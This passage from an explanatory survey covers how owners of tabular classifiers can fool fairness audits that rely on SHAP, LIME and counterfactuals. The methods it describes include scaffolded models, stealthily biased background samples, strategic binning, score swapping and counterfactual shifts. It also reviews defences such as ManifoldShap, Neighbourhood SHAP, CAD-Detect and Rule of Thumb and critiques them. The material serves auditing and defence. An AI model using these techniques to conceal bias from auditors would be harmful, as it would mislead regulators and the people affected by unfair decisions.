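Dividing by p(x_S) means that rare people count fully in explanations for people like them. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is over 90. A lender can change the model's scores for this group without visibly affecting its overall accuracy. When age is the only known feature of a 93-year-old applicant, the conditional average covers nobody outside the group, so her explanation may change completely. The guarantee for models that agree on all real data doesn't apply here, because the original and changed models disagree about some real people.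 An auditor who tests a few hundred records would probably miss these people.

The researchers trained a network on census data after deliberately adding a bias related to sex. They then retrained it to reverse its dependence on sex for inputs unlike the real data, while its predictions stayed the same for more than 99% of the test records. The marginal Shapley value for sex became negative. The conditional values changed less, but still fell by more than half.

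I don't think this proves that an owner can halve conditional values at will. For the surrogate method, Yeh and colleagues retrained the surrogate itself, which barely changed its error. This attack works only if the owner supplies the surrogate, so an auditor could avoid it by training her own on the model's outputs for real records. For the sampling method, they estimated the density with a detector and kept its output between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so implausible records always retained some weight. Part of the fall may therefore come from a poor density estimate. The theoretical weakness is still real, and every practical method has to rely on some estimate.

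### Weighting outputs by how common the record is

Yeh and colleagues' own proposal, Joint Baseline Shapley, goes back to replacing missing values from a single reference record x′, but multiplies the model's output by the density of the resulting mixture:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) · p(x_S, x′_rest)

In the loan example, suppose half the applicants have both a permanent job and a monthly salary and half have neither. The two invented applicants have a density of zero, so their scores a and b disappear from the calculation. The weighted score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the real applicant and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the reference record. The job and the salary each get an attribution of 0.175, which the owner can't alter by changing a and b.

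Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies the conditions they consider desirable. One of these, robustness, requires that if a change to the model, multiplied by the density, is small everywhere, the change in v is small too. In the census experiment, the value for sex fell only slightly. The method also takes little compute. For a set of photographs in 50 classes, training the detector that estimates the density took 74 seconds, while training a surrogate took 2,976.

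The difficulty is that the two attributions in the loan example add up to 0.35, the difference between the weighted scores, and not to the 0.7 by which the actual scores differ. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the method therefore explains f multiplied by p rather than f. Their counterexample has two independent standard normal features and the model

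f(x) = exp(x₁² / 2)

Joint Baseline Shapley multiplies the model's output by the density of the data. If the model is f(x) = exp(x₁²/2) and the density is p(x) = exp(−x₁²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2) / (2π), x₁ cancels and the product is exp(−x₂²/2) / (2π). Joint Baseline Shapley then assigns all the credit to x₂, although the model depends only on x₁.

The model in this example is contrived to cancel the density, but tests on photographs gave a similar result. Yeh and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how quickly the output fell, with lower scores being better. When they measured the output multiplied by the density, their method scored 0.207, better than the 0.27 for the version without density weights. When they measured the model's output alone, their method scored 0.549, worse than the unweighted version's 0.504. This is the pattern to expect if the method explains the product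 of output and density, although deletion tests have their own problems with unfamiliar inputs.

### Discarding implausible mixtures

Taufiq and colleagues use the data in a different way. Their method, ManifoldShap, draws replacement values as marginal SHAP does, throws away every mixture that falls outside a chosen region Z, and averages the model's outputs on the rest:

v(S) = E{ f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) lies in Z }

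The region Z should contain the realistic records. In practice, a detector or a density estimate determines which mixtures belong to it. The model's behavior outside Z cannot affect the explanation. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no other method of this general type with the same protection samples from a distribution closer to that of marginal SHAP.

The result is a compromise, and the size of Z determines where it falls. For the model that returns x₁, with a correlation of 0.9 and the record (1,1), the methods divide the credit as follows:

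| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, Z holds the densest 99.9% of the data | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ManifoldShap, Z holds the densest 95% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Joint Baseline Shapley, reference record (0,0), rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When only x₂ = 1 is known, ManifoldShap draws x₁ from its whole distribution but discards values that are unusual when x₂ = 1. With the larger region, it keeps values between about −0.66 and 2.46, which average 0.41, and x₂ gets credit for half of that average. A smaller region protects better against manipulation, but it keeps a narrower range with a higher average, so x₂ gets more credit even though the model ignores it.

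If real data occupy a very thin region, ManifoldShap is no longer a compromise. If the records are just (1,1) and (0,0), the only mixture left is (1,1), and ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.25, as the conditional method does. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses accuracy when the region is sparse or has far fewer dimensions than the input space.

Their first experiment used the same kind of model with a correlation of 0.85 and 500 records. Marginal SHAP correctly ranked x₁ first for every record. ManifoldShap wrongly ranked x₂ first for 4% of the records, compared with about 20% for a version of Joint Baseline Shapley that averages over many reference records and more than 30% for the conditional method. The researchers then altered the model outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data, so that it responded strongly to x₂ there. After this change, marginal SHAP ranked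 x₂ first for more than half the records, while ManifoldShap did so for about 10%, the lowest share of any method.

They also repeated the scaffolding attack on the COMPAS and Communities and Crime data, but this time the two harmless columns were positively correlated with race. Marginal SHAP, the conditional method and the averaged version of Joint Baseline Shapley all ranked a harmless column first more often than race. The conditional method failed because it gives credit to anything that correlates with race, not because of invented records. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked a harmless column first.

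ManifoldShap succeeded largely because the same region Z determined both where the classifier switched to its harmless rule and which mixtures ManifoldShap discarded. The harmless rule therefore could not influence the explanation. A regulator would have to draw her own boundary without seeing the owner's. If her region included mixtures that the owner's detector had flagged as queries, the harmless rule would again contribute to the explanation.

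## Defences that change the sampling or look for inconsistent answers

A scaffolded classifier has to tell an explainer's queries from real records. An auditor may therefore try to send queries that resemble real people's records, check whether the model's answers to her queries are consistent with its answers about real people, or avoid using altered records.

### Favouring similar reference records

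Ordinary SHAP borrows replacement values from the whole background data. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference records that resemble the person being explained. Its value function is a weighted average over the reference records rᵢ:

v(S) = Σ wᵢ · f(x_S, rᵢ,rest) / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ = exp(−D(x_rest, rᵢ,rest)² / σ²)

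D is the distance between the person's own values and the reference record's, counting only the features that SHAP treats as missing. The bandwidth σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A very large σ gives all reference records the same weight, as in ordinary Kernel SHAP. A small σ gives most of the weight to mixtures whose borrowed values are close to the person's own, so these mixtures stay close to a real record.

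Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested whether a model's owner could still recognise Neighbourhood SHAP's queries by training random forests and boosted decision trees to separate them from real records. The detectors failed when the reference values came from a small enough neighbourhood. The researchers also rebuilt the scaffolded COMPAS classifier with one unrelated column. With σ at 0.5, that column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP's explanations, and race received a larger share of the total attribution than under Kernel SHAP. But this test covered only ten defendants, and the original attack had not completely hidden race from ordinary SHAP either.

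The program applies the weights after the model has answered, so it still sends the implausible mixtures and then ignores most of the answers. This saves queries, because an auditor can try many values of σ on the same set of answers. However, the owner still sees the implausible mixtures and could apply the harmless rule to everything until the audit is over.

### What a small neighbourhood leaves out

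Neighbourhood SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output in the neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrinks, that difference shrinks towards zero. Take again the model that returns its first input, with two standard normal features, a correlation of 0.9 and the record (1,1):

| Bandwidth σ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (Kernel SHAP) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
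| 1 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.0038 | −0.0012 | 0.0026 |

The model never uses x₂, yet x₂ gets a negative attribution. With σ at 1 and both features missing, records close to (1,1) in both features get the most weight, and the average output is 0.79. Once x₂ is known, only the distance in x₁ counts, and the average falls to 0.67. As σ shrinks, the attribution of x₂ grows from zero to almost a third the size of x₁'s, although Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write that their method can keep the properties of marginal Shapley values if σ is small enough.

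The researchers rescale the attributions before comparing them, which also magnifies the sampling error in very small numbers. They acknowledge that the results vary more where data are sparse. As one remedy, they suggest choosing σ so that the closest quarter of the records carries at most three quarters of the weight.

A small neighbourhood can also nearly exclude the comparison an auditor needs. If race is coded as 0 or 1 and σ is 0.5, a reference record with a different race gets exp(−4), or about 2%, of the weight of an otherwise identical record with the same race. The auditor can then learn little from the explanation about how the model would treat the defendant if his race were different.

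The local comparison is useful for other purposes. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of daily bicycle rentals on a very hot day. SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution because warm days generally have more rentals, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small σ gave it a negative one. Both are reasonable, since the correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 over all days and −0.08 among similarly hot days. An auditor who switches to local sampling to avoid deception therefore also changes what the attribution measures, and may get a different result even for a model that isn't built to deceive.

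### Constraints, manifolds and generators

Shrotri and colleagues introduced CLIME in 2022 as a version of LIME that restricts the altered copies with explicit constraints. For census data, a constraint might exclude anyone who is both "never married" and a "husband". Carmichael and Scheirer report that CLIME mitigates the scaffolding attack but needs discrete data and constraints written by hand with expert knowledge. The constraints exclude only combinations that somebody thought of, whereas the owner's detector can learn less obvious ones from the data.

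EMaP, which Vu, Mai and Thai published in the same year, doesn't need such rules. It estimates the data manifold and alters records along its orthogonal directions, aiming to preserve the overall shape of the data. Carmichael and Scheirer report that it also helps against scaffolding.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained data generators on real records and drew the altered copies from those generators to make the samples more realistic. This made LIME and SHAP more robust to manipulation. An auditor needs enough real data to train a generator, and the explanation depends partly on how good the generator is.

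Like ManifoldShap, more realistic sampling can't separate features that always go together, such as the job and the salary in the loan example.

### Comparing a query with similar real people

Carmichael and Scheirer look at the model's answers instead of trying to disguise the queries. If a model labels an altered record high-risk but labels the most similar real defendants low-risk, it may be applying a different rule to the altered record. Their method, KNN-CAD (k-nearest neighbours conditional anomaly detection), scores each answer as follows:

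1. Collect real records, preferably ones the owner did not use for training, and ask the model to label them.
2. For a query z, find the 15 most similar of these records.
3. Split the 15 into those with the same label as z and those with the other label, and find the distance from z to the farthest record in each group. If a group is empty, treat its distance as infinite.
4. Calculate the score s(z) = d_other / (d_other + d_same).

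The score is 1 if all 15 neighbours have the same label as z and 0 if none do. A low score means the answer is suspicious. The method needs only the model's final decisions, so it works even when the owner doesn't reveal probabilities.

Using the farthest record in each group can produce odd scores. Suppose 14 neighbours agree with z, the farthest at a distance of 4, and one disagrees at a distance of 2. The score is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33, although 14 of the 15 neighbours agree with z. Carmichael and Scheirer found that other ways of summarising the distances separated honest and scaffolded classifiers about equally well.

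CAD-Detect uses these scores to judge the whole model. It uses 90% of the auditor's records as possible neighbours and scores the other 10%. It also alters that 10% as LIME or SHAP would and scores the altered copies. It then measures the area between the two cumulative distributions of scores. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this area is essentially the average score of the real records minus that of the altered copies. Scaffolding increases the area because the harmless rule ignores the sensitive feature, so its answers often differ from those the biased rule gave for similar people.

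| Data set and explainer | No scaffolding | One harmless column | Two harmless columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 | not tested |
| German Credit, SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold between about 0.00 and 0.12 separates the scaffolded classifiers from the others. For LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore detected every attack without a false alarm, but they derived these ranges from the same results. Across ten trials, the relevant LIME figures had standard deviations of about 0.01, which is as large as the width of the LIME range. I would not rely on the LIME threshold for a new data set.

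The comparison cases were also easy, because the classifiers without scaffolding were rules that used a single feature. Their outputs were no more erratic on unrealistic inputs than on real records. CAD-Detect might also flag a model without scaffolding if its outputs are erratic where it has no data, as with Hooker and Mentch's neural networks. Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments don't show how often this would happen.

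### Dropping suspicious answers

CAD-Defend is meant to repair the explanation. It generates the explainer's usual queries, discards those whose KNN-CAD score is below a threshold (0.75 in the experiments), and generates more until enough remain. LIME or SHAP then computes its explanation from the remaining queries. By the formula above, a query scores at least 0.75 only if all its neighbours agree with it, or if the farthest neighbour that disagrees is at least three times as distant as the farthest that agrees.

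Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the repair worked by the rank correlation between the explainer's ordering of features and the features the classifier used. These correlations are low even for accurate explanations, because only one feature matters and the order of the rest is arbitrary.

| Scaffolded classifier | Attacked explanation | With CAD-Defend | Same explainer, no scaffolding or defence |
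|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME, two harmless columns | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS, SHAP, two harmless columns | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| German Credit, SHAP | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME, one harmless column | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The defence made race and gender prominent again in the explanations on COMPAS and German Credit. It failed most clearly for LIME on Communities and Crime with one harmless column, where it made the racial feature rank second more often but did not restore it to first place.

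Filtering can also damage the explanation of a model that hasn't been manipulated. The queries that reveal an important feature are those whose output changes, and these outputs are also more likely to differ from those of similar records. In a table with 100 columns, two records can be close neighbours even though they differ in the one column the rule uses. This may be why CAD-Defend lowered LIME's correlation from 0.21 to 0.16 for the unscaffolded rule on Communities and Crime. However, it raised SHAP's correlation for the same rule from 0.08 to 0.20.

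KNN-CAD needed few reference records, and its performance hardly fell when it had only 10% of the COMPAS data to train on. CAD-Detect's results stabilised after about 1,000 altered copies, whereas LIME and SHAP generate millions to explain the whole test set. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that representative real records may be expensive or difficult to obtain, and that the model's owner may charge for queries or become suspicious if too many arrive at once.

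### Repeating the explanation

Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, look for inconsistency between repeated explanations of the same prediction. Their method, FISCAR, turns each explanation into a single number:

V = Σ { f(x) − v(top m features) }²

The sum runs over m from 1 to the number of features. V is small if the highest-ranked features alone nearly reproduce the model's output. LIME and SHAP both sample at random, so V changes from run to run. It changes more for a scaffolded classifier, whose answers can come from either of two rules. The researchers ran each explanation 20 times and flagged a prediction if the variance of V exceeded a threshold.

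| | COMPAS, LIME | COMPAS, SHAP | German Credit, LIME | German Credit, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected by FISCAR | 96.85% | 97.57% | 100% | 83.89% |
| Sensitive feature among the top three | 14.57% | 70.50% | 2.22% | 25.56% |

These detection rates are hard to interpret because Tang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. A test that flagged every prediction would score 100% throughout. They also chose the threshold using a tenth of the test cases, for which they knew whether the model was scaffolded. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know this. Still, FISCAR needs no reference labels from similar people, and a high variance is a reason to distrust an explanation even if nobody is cheating.

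### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues combine LIME and SHAP in a method called SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value. They hoped it would have both LIME's resistance to mediocre detectors and SHAP's more gradual decline as the detector improves.

On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the owner's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, roughly where LIME alone failed, and then declined gradually. SHLIME therefore improves on LIME mainly by failing less abruptly.

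Multiplication is a poor way to combine the scores. If LIME gives race a coefficient of zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP value, so completely deceiving just one explainer removes race from the combined explanation. Chauhan and colleagues justify using SHAP values as scaling factors by saying that these values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and the product of two negative scores is positive.

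The attacks in this test used detectors designed for LIME or for SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one for SHLIME, so they can't fairly compare its robustness with that of LIME and SHAP. A model's owner could train a detector on both sets of queries at once.

### Explaining decisions the model has already made

Rule of Thumb sends the model no altered records. Rawal and colleagues define a feature as important if knowing its value helps someone predict the model's decision. They fit one additive model to the decisions C(x) that the original model has already made about real people:

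C(x) ≈ F( Σ f_j(x_j) + G )

The sum runs over the features that are currently known. G is the best guess when nothing is known, and F converts the total into a probability if the decision is a class. During training, the program repeatedly hides randomly chosen features and adjusts the functions f_j so that the remaining features predict the decision as well as possible. The importance of feature j for a person is f_j(x_j).

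On the scaffolded classifiers, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first for every person in COMPAS and German Credit and for about 90% of the communities in Communities and Crime. It never ranked a harmless column first. This is the strongest result of the newer proposals. The method succeeds because it never uses invented records, so the way the owner's classifier treats them can't affect the explanation.

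The test was still favourable because the biased rules used a single feature, which therefore almost completely predicted the decisions. When features are correlated, Rule of Thumb has the same difficulty as conditional Shapley values. For example, a model might return x₁ when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. For the record (1,1), minimising squared error while hiding each feature half the time gives x₁ an importance of 0.75 and x₂ an importance of 0.56. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses x₂.

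An additive model can also miss a feature that the decision depends on. Suppose a lender looks at two binary features, gender and one unrelated to it, and approves an applicant only if exactly one of them is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone predicts the decision, so Rule of Thumb gives both an importance of zero. Ordinary SHAP gives each of them −0.25 for an applicant with two 1s, because changing either feature would reverse the decision. A model owner who knew the auditor would use Rule of Thumb could hide such a rule without scaffolding.

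Rule of Thumb is nonetheless useful when an auditor can't query the model at all. Rawal and colleagues applied it to data that the news organisation The Markup had collected about Amazon's product rankings. Auditors in this position usually train a second model to imitate the first and then explain the imitation. Five such imitations predicted the rankings with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72, but SHAP ranked features differently depending on which one the researchers explained.

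Rule of Thumb ranked whether Amazon owned the brand as the most important feature, often followed by whether Amazon sold the product itself. Rawal and colleagues say the analysis with imitation models had missed the second feature. However, that feature also ranked second by coefficient in two of the imitation models.

### When the owner knows the defence

Most of these tests used classifiers designed to recognise the queries of ordinary LIME or SHAP. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues came closest to testing an attacker who knows about the defence, because their detectors had to recognise locally sampled queries. It is less clear whether their scaffolded COMPAS classifier was also designed to recognise such queries.

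Carmichael and Scheirer discuss an owner who notices that many consecutive queries are variations on the same record and applies the harmless rule to all of them. They suggest mixing queries about different people to make the pattern harder to see, but they did not test this. They also left out an owner who uses the harmless rule only occasionally, which would make the inconsistencies rarer.

An attacker could evade CAD-Detect more directly by choosing a harmless rule that usually agrees with the biased one. In an idealised case, the detector recognises every altered copy, and all of a copy's neighbours have the label that the biased rule would give it. Each copy then scores 1 if the two rules agree on it and 0 if they don't. If the harmless rule uses a random column, the rules agree half the time, so the gap in average score between real and altered records is 0.5. If it uses postcode and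 agrees with the racial rule 90% of the time, the gap is only 0.1. That is below the threshold needed for LIME but above the lowest threshold that worked for SHAP.

This disguise would have a drawback for the owner, because the explanation would show postcode as the main reason for the decisions. An auditor who knew how closely postcode follows race would have good grounds to investigate further.

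## Misleading choices of reference data, feature coding and counterfactuals

A model's owner can mislead an auditor without giving the model a second decision rule. The owner can choose the records that SHAP compares people with, recode a feature before the explainer sees it, or release one true explanation and withhold another. CAD-Detect flags models that treat altered records differently from similar real ones, so it does not flag a model that applies the same rule to every query.

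### Choosing whom to compare with

SHAP measures each feature against the background data, the reference records that supply replacement values. For a linear model that gives feature i the weight wᵢ, the attribution is

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of feature i in the background data)

If a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, a background average of 0.2 gives it an attribution of 1.6. Raising the average to 0.7 reduces the attribution to 0.6. The model and the person's score are the same in both cases, and the sum rule still holds because the baseline rises by as much as the attribution falls.

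No background dataset is obviously correct. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that using zero, the mean or the median can give quite different attributions. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice hardly matters as long as the reference data follow the same distribution as the training data. That is reasonable for large samples, but many people run SHAP with only 100 background records.

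Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times, each time with a new random background of 100 records. For a neural network on 45,000 credit records, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The sampling budget was large enough to cover practically every combination of the ten features, so the disagreement likely came from the background sample. Results were much more stable on two smaller data sets, where the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% of runs.

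An owner who dislikes one explanation can therefore run SHAP again and may get a more favourable one without falsifying anything. Using cluster centres as the background makes repeated runs agree, but Hwang and colleagues found that on the credit data the top three features often differed from those computed with the whole training set. They recommend reporting several runs instead of one. An auditor should also ask how the owner chose the background records and how many times they were drawn.

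### A biased sample that passes the auditor's tests

Rerunning SHAP until it gives a misleading result is slow, because most random samples give similar averages. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) choose the sample deliberately. In their scenario, an auditor has the model's scores for everyone in a company's files and sees that one group scores lower than another. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features, such as physical strength in a job that involves heavy lifting. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, comparing people from the lower-scoring group with background records from the other group and averaging the attributions.

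For privacy reasons, the company sends only a sample of complete records from each group. It draws the first sample honestly and biases the second.

Suppose, for example, that a model adds 0.4 to the scores of men who own a home and nothing to anyone else's. If SHAP compares a woman who owns a home with a man who owns one, gender gets an attribution of −0.4. If the man rents, gender gets −0.2, because switching gender changes the score only in the mixture that includes her home ownership. Sending the auditor a sample with more male renters therefore makes gender look less important. But it also lowers the scores in the sample, which the auditor can compare with the scores she already has.

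The company needs records that shrink the attribution and keep the scores looking normal. It gives each possible background record zⱼ a weight ωⱼ and minimises

β · Σ ωⱼ φ_s(zⱼ) + λ · W

Here φ_s(zⱼ) is the sensitive feature's average attribution when zⱼ is the background record, and β is the sign of the original attribution, so the first term pushes the feature's attribution towards zero. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move to turn the original distribution into the weighted one. The constant λ sets how much priority the company gives to staying close to the original distribution. The company then draws the background sample using these weights.

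The auditor applies two tests to each group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of scores in the sample with that of a fair sample, and the Wald test compares the sample's average score with the average for the whole group. Together they have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The company runs the same tests 100 times for each λ and discards settings that the auditor would catch too often.

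Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 records. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% on COMPAS and a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and by about half on the 1994 census data and Communities and Crime, where the best attacks also reached 90%. In one census example, gender moved from the most negative attribution to sixth place. Repeatedly drawing honest samples and keeping the best one achieved less in the same time. Baniecki and Biecek's genetic algorithm, which alters the background records themselves and can produce unrealistic ones, also achieved less in that time, and the auditor's tests systematically detected it.

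The company had already tried its biased samples against the same tests, so the tests' failure to catch them is not very surprising. The tests also compare only scores, so an auditor with other information could check more than they do. In the home-ownership example, an auditor who knew what share of men in the files owned a home could compare it with the share in the sample, even if the scores matched perfectly.

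Laberge and colleagues note that the attack hides one sensitive feature at a time, with only preliminary results for hiding several, and that it applies only to marginal Shapley values. The formula for linear models implies another limit. If gender is coded 0 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other, gender gets the same attribution in a linear model whichever background records the company sends, so the attack needs a model in which the effect of gender depends on other features.

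The auditor in this scenario also has a simple countermeasure. She already has a score for each person in the files, so she can pick 200 scores at random, ask for those people's records, and run the model on them to check that the scores match. To mislead her, the company would then have to forge records, which is riskier than selecting convenient ones.

### How binning changes an attribution

Data teams routinely replace exact ages with ranges or merge small categories. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) showed that an owner can use such steps to make a sensitive feature look unimportant. For one person in a US census data set, age had the largest attribution when SHAP received exact ages. It fell to fifth when the researchers kept the same model but grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width and represented each range by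 its median age.

Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to a loan score for each year of age, the applicant is 30, and the background ages are 35, 45, 55 and 65. The average background age is 50, so her age gets an attribution of −0.20. Now the lender codes everyone under 50 as 40 and everyone else as 60. The background average is still 50, but the applicant is coded as 40, so her age gets an attribution of only −0.10. Her score also rises by 0.10, because the model now receives 40 as her age instead of 30.

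Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proves that this holds for any model. If q is the rule that replaces an age with its range's representative value, then

SHAP(f with q applied first, x, B) = SHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

where B is the background data. Binning before the model is exactly the same as explaining a slightly different person against slightly different background records. The explanation may be accurate for that person, but she isn't the one who applied.

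Hwang and colleagues also used a program to try 300 sets of boundaries for the age ranges and find the one that pushed age furthest down the ranking. The chosen set had to keep fidelity, here the share of people whose attributions still add up to the original decision, at least as high as ranges of equal width did. When they merged the White and Black categories, race's importance fell close to zero in a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, because the data given to SHAP no longer distinguished the two groups.

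| Coding given to SHAP | Fidelity, income model | Fidelity, insurance model |
|---|---|---|
| Age in 2 ranges | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Age in 7 ranges | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| White and Black merged, Asian and other merged | 98.1% | 98.0% |

An auditor who adds up the attributions and compares the result with each real decision would therefore find a mismatch for about one person in nine when age is grouped into the coarsest ranges, but only about one in fifty when racial categories are merged. Many people would put the lower rate down to rounding or noise.

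Patel asked whether LIME has the same weakness and whether the changes are larger than the explainers' random variation. He trained a random forest on the 1994 census data and, without changing the forest, grouped age into three, five or ten ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. He then explained predictions for the same 120 people under each coding, several times with different random seeds.

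| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Codings in which age's attribution changed more than between two runs on unchanged data | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Size of the typical change compared with that variation | 2.4 to 59 times | 0.06 to 3.2 times |
| People with a large change in age's attribution but the same predicted class | 45% to 94% | 0% to 55% |

Validating the model would hardly reveal the recoding, because the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people and the forest's ROC-AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst.

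The factor of 59 overstates the effect, because SHAP's random variation was tiny in this experiment. With three ranges of equal width, the median change in age's attribution was about two percentage points of predicted probability. The order of features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same under every coding. This is consistent with the earlier finding that age could fall from first to fifth place, because that finding came from one person's explanation, while Patel reports medians for ordinary ranges that nobody had chosen to deceive. Routine binning may therefore matter most to someone who reads the size of an attribution, although an owner who intends to deceive can also change the ranking. Patel's results cover one feature, one data set and one type of model.

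LIME's smaller response to feature coding is not a good reason to prefer it to SHAP. Its attributions varied about five times as much as SHAP's between identical runs, and this variation can hide a real effect. LIME also fits a straight line through the steps that binning creates, which may hide them. By default, it sorts numeric features into four ranges of its own, but Patel switched this option off for the main comparison. The R² that LIME reports did not help detect the effect of coding, since its median was between 0.543 and 0.545 under every coding.

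An auditor's best protection is to see the data before it is recoded. Hwang and colleagues describe a scenario in which the auditor receives only processed data, and they recommend that audits cover data engineering as well as the model. Patel recommends keeping a record of the preprocessing with each explanation. With the original values and the coding rules, an auditor can rerun SHAP on exact ages and unmerged categories and compare the ranking with the one from the recoded data.

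### Scores that change owners

Someone can also alter the scores between the model and the auditor. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) consider an attacker who controls a logging or reporting system and knows each person's protected group, but can't see inside the model. The attack sorts people by score and repeatedly swaps the scores of neighbours from different groups, with a set probability. This leaves the list of scores unchanged but assigns some of them to different people.

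For a logistic regression that predicts diabetes, the absolute gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell from 0.47 to as little as 0.01. SHAP's attribution for gender fell to nearly zero, presumably because gender no longer predicted a person's score. The attack was less reliable on German Credit, where five of the six settings for a neural network widened an initial gap of only 0.06.

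Khan and Khan tested no defence, but an auditor could look for inconsistent scores. An ordinary model gives a record the same score whatever else is in the batch, whereas here the score depends on a person's neighbours in the ranking and on chance. The auditor should therefore be able to expose the swaps by resubmitting the same records in different batches or sending them directly to the model. If she has only a log, she can ask some of the people in it what score or decision they received.

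### Counterfactuals that depend on where the search starts

Some lenders may prefer to give applicants a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the decision, such as "you would have been approved if you earned €5,000 more." It should describe the smallest change that leads to approval. Researchers call the size of this change its cost, and auditors can check fairness by comparing the cost for men and women.

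Many programs find the counterfactual x′ by minimising

λ · (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability to approval, and the second measures the distance from the applicant's real record. The program starts at x and moves step by step in whichever direction lowers the total. It stops when no small step lowers the total further, even if a much closer solution lies elsewhere.

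Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit this and learned a small shift δ to add to the input. When the search starts from people's real records, it ends far away for both groups, so a favourable decision looks equally hard to get. When the model's owner first adds δ to the records of the favoured group, the search ends at a much closer solution. In one loan example, changing a man's age by half a year led the search to find that much smaller changes would get him approved.

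The results for Communities and Crime compare mostly Black communities with the others. A good outcome here is a prediction of low violent crime.

| Search method | Cost, mostly Black communities | Cost, other communities | Cost, other communities after the shift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Version that changes fewer features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
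| Search guided by typical examples | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE, which proposes several options | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

For the first method, the shift totaled only 0.8 standard deviations across all 99 features. The network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. DiCE left a visible gap between the groups even before the shift, so an auditor might have been suspicious. On German Credit, where the search could change only seven features, the shift roughly halved the costs.

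Each counterfactual is true in the sense that the model would approve the changed record, but it isn't the smallest change that would win approval. Checking whether the counterfactuals are realistic does little to reveal the manipulation, because those from the manipulated networks were about as realistic as those from ordinary ones.

Changing the starting point is more effective. When the search began from a randomly perturbed copy of each record, the 20-fold reduction shrank to 1.2-fold. The manipulated network's accuracy also fell to 75.3%. Slack and colleagues count this as a drawback of the defence, but an auditor's choice of starting point can't affect the accuracy of an honest owner's model. Two other defences have greater drawbacks. Letting the search change fewer features weakened the attack but rules out some useful advice, and using a network with a quarter of the parameters lowered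 accuracy from about 80% to 72%.

An auditor can therefore search from many points around each record and keep the result that requires the smallest change. She should do this for both groups and compare the results with the advice that applicants received. The attack also assumes that the model's owner knows which search method she will use. Slack and colleagues did not test whether a network built to mislead one method also misleads another.

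### Choosing which counterfactual to release

A model's owner can also mislead by choosing which true counterfactual to report. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A lender tells a rejected woman that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't mention that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

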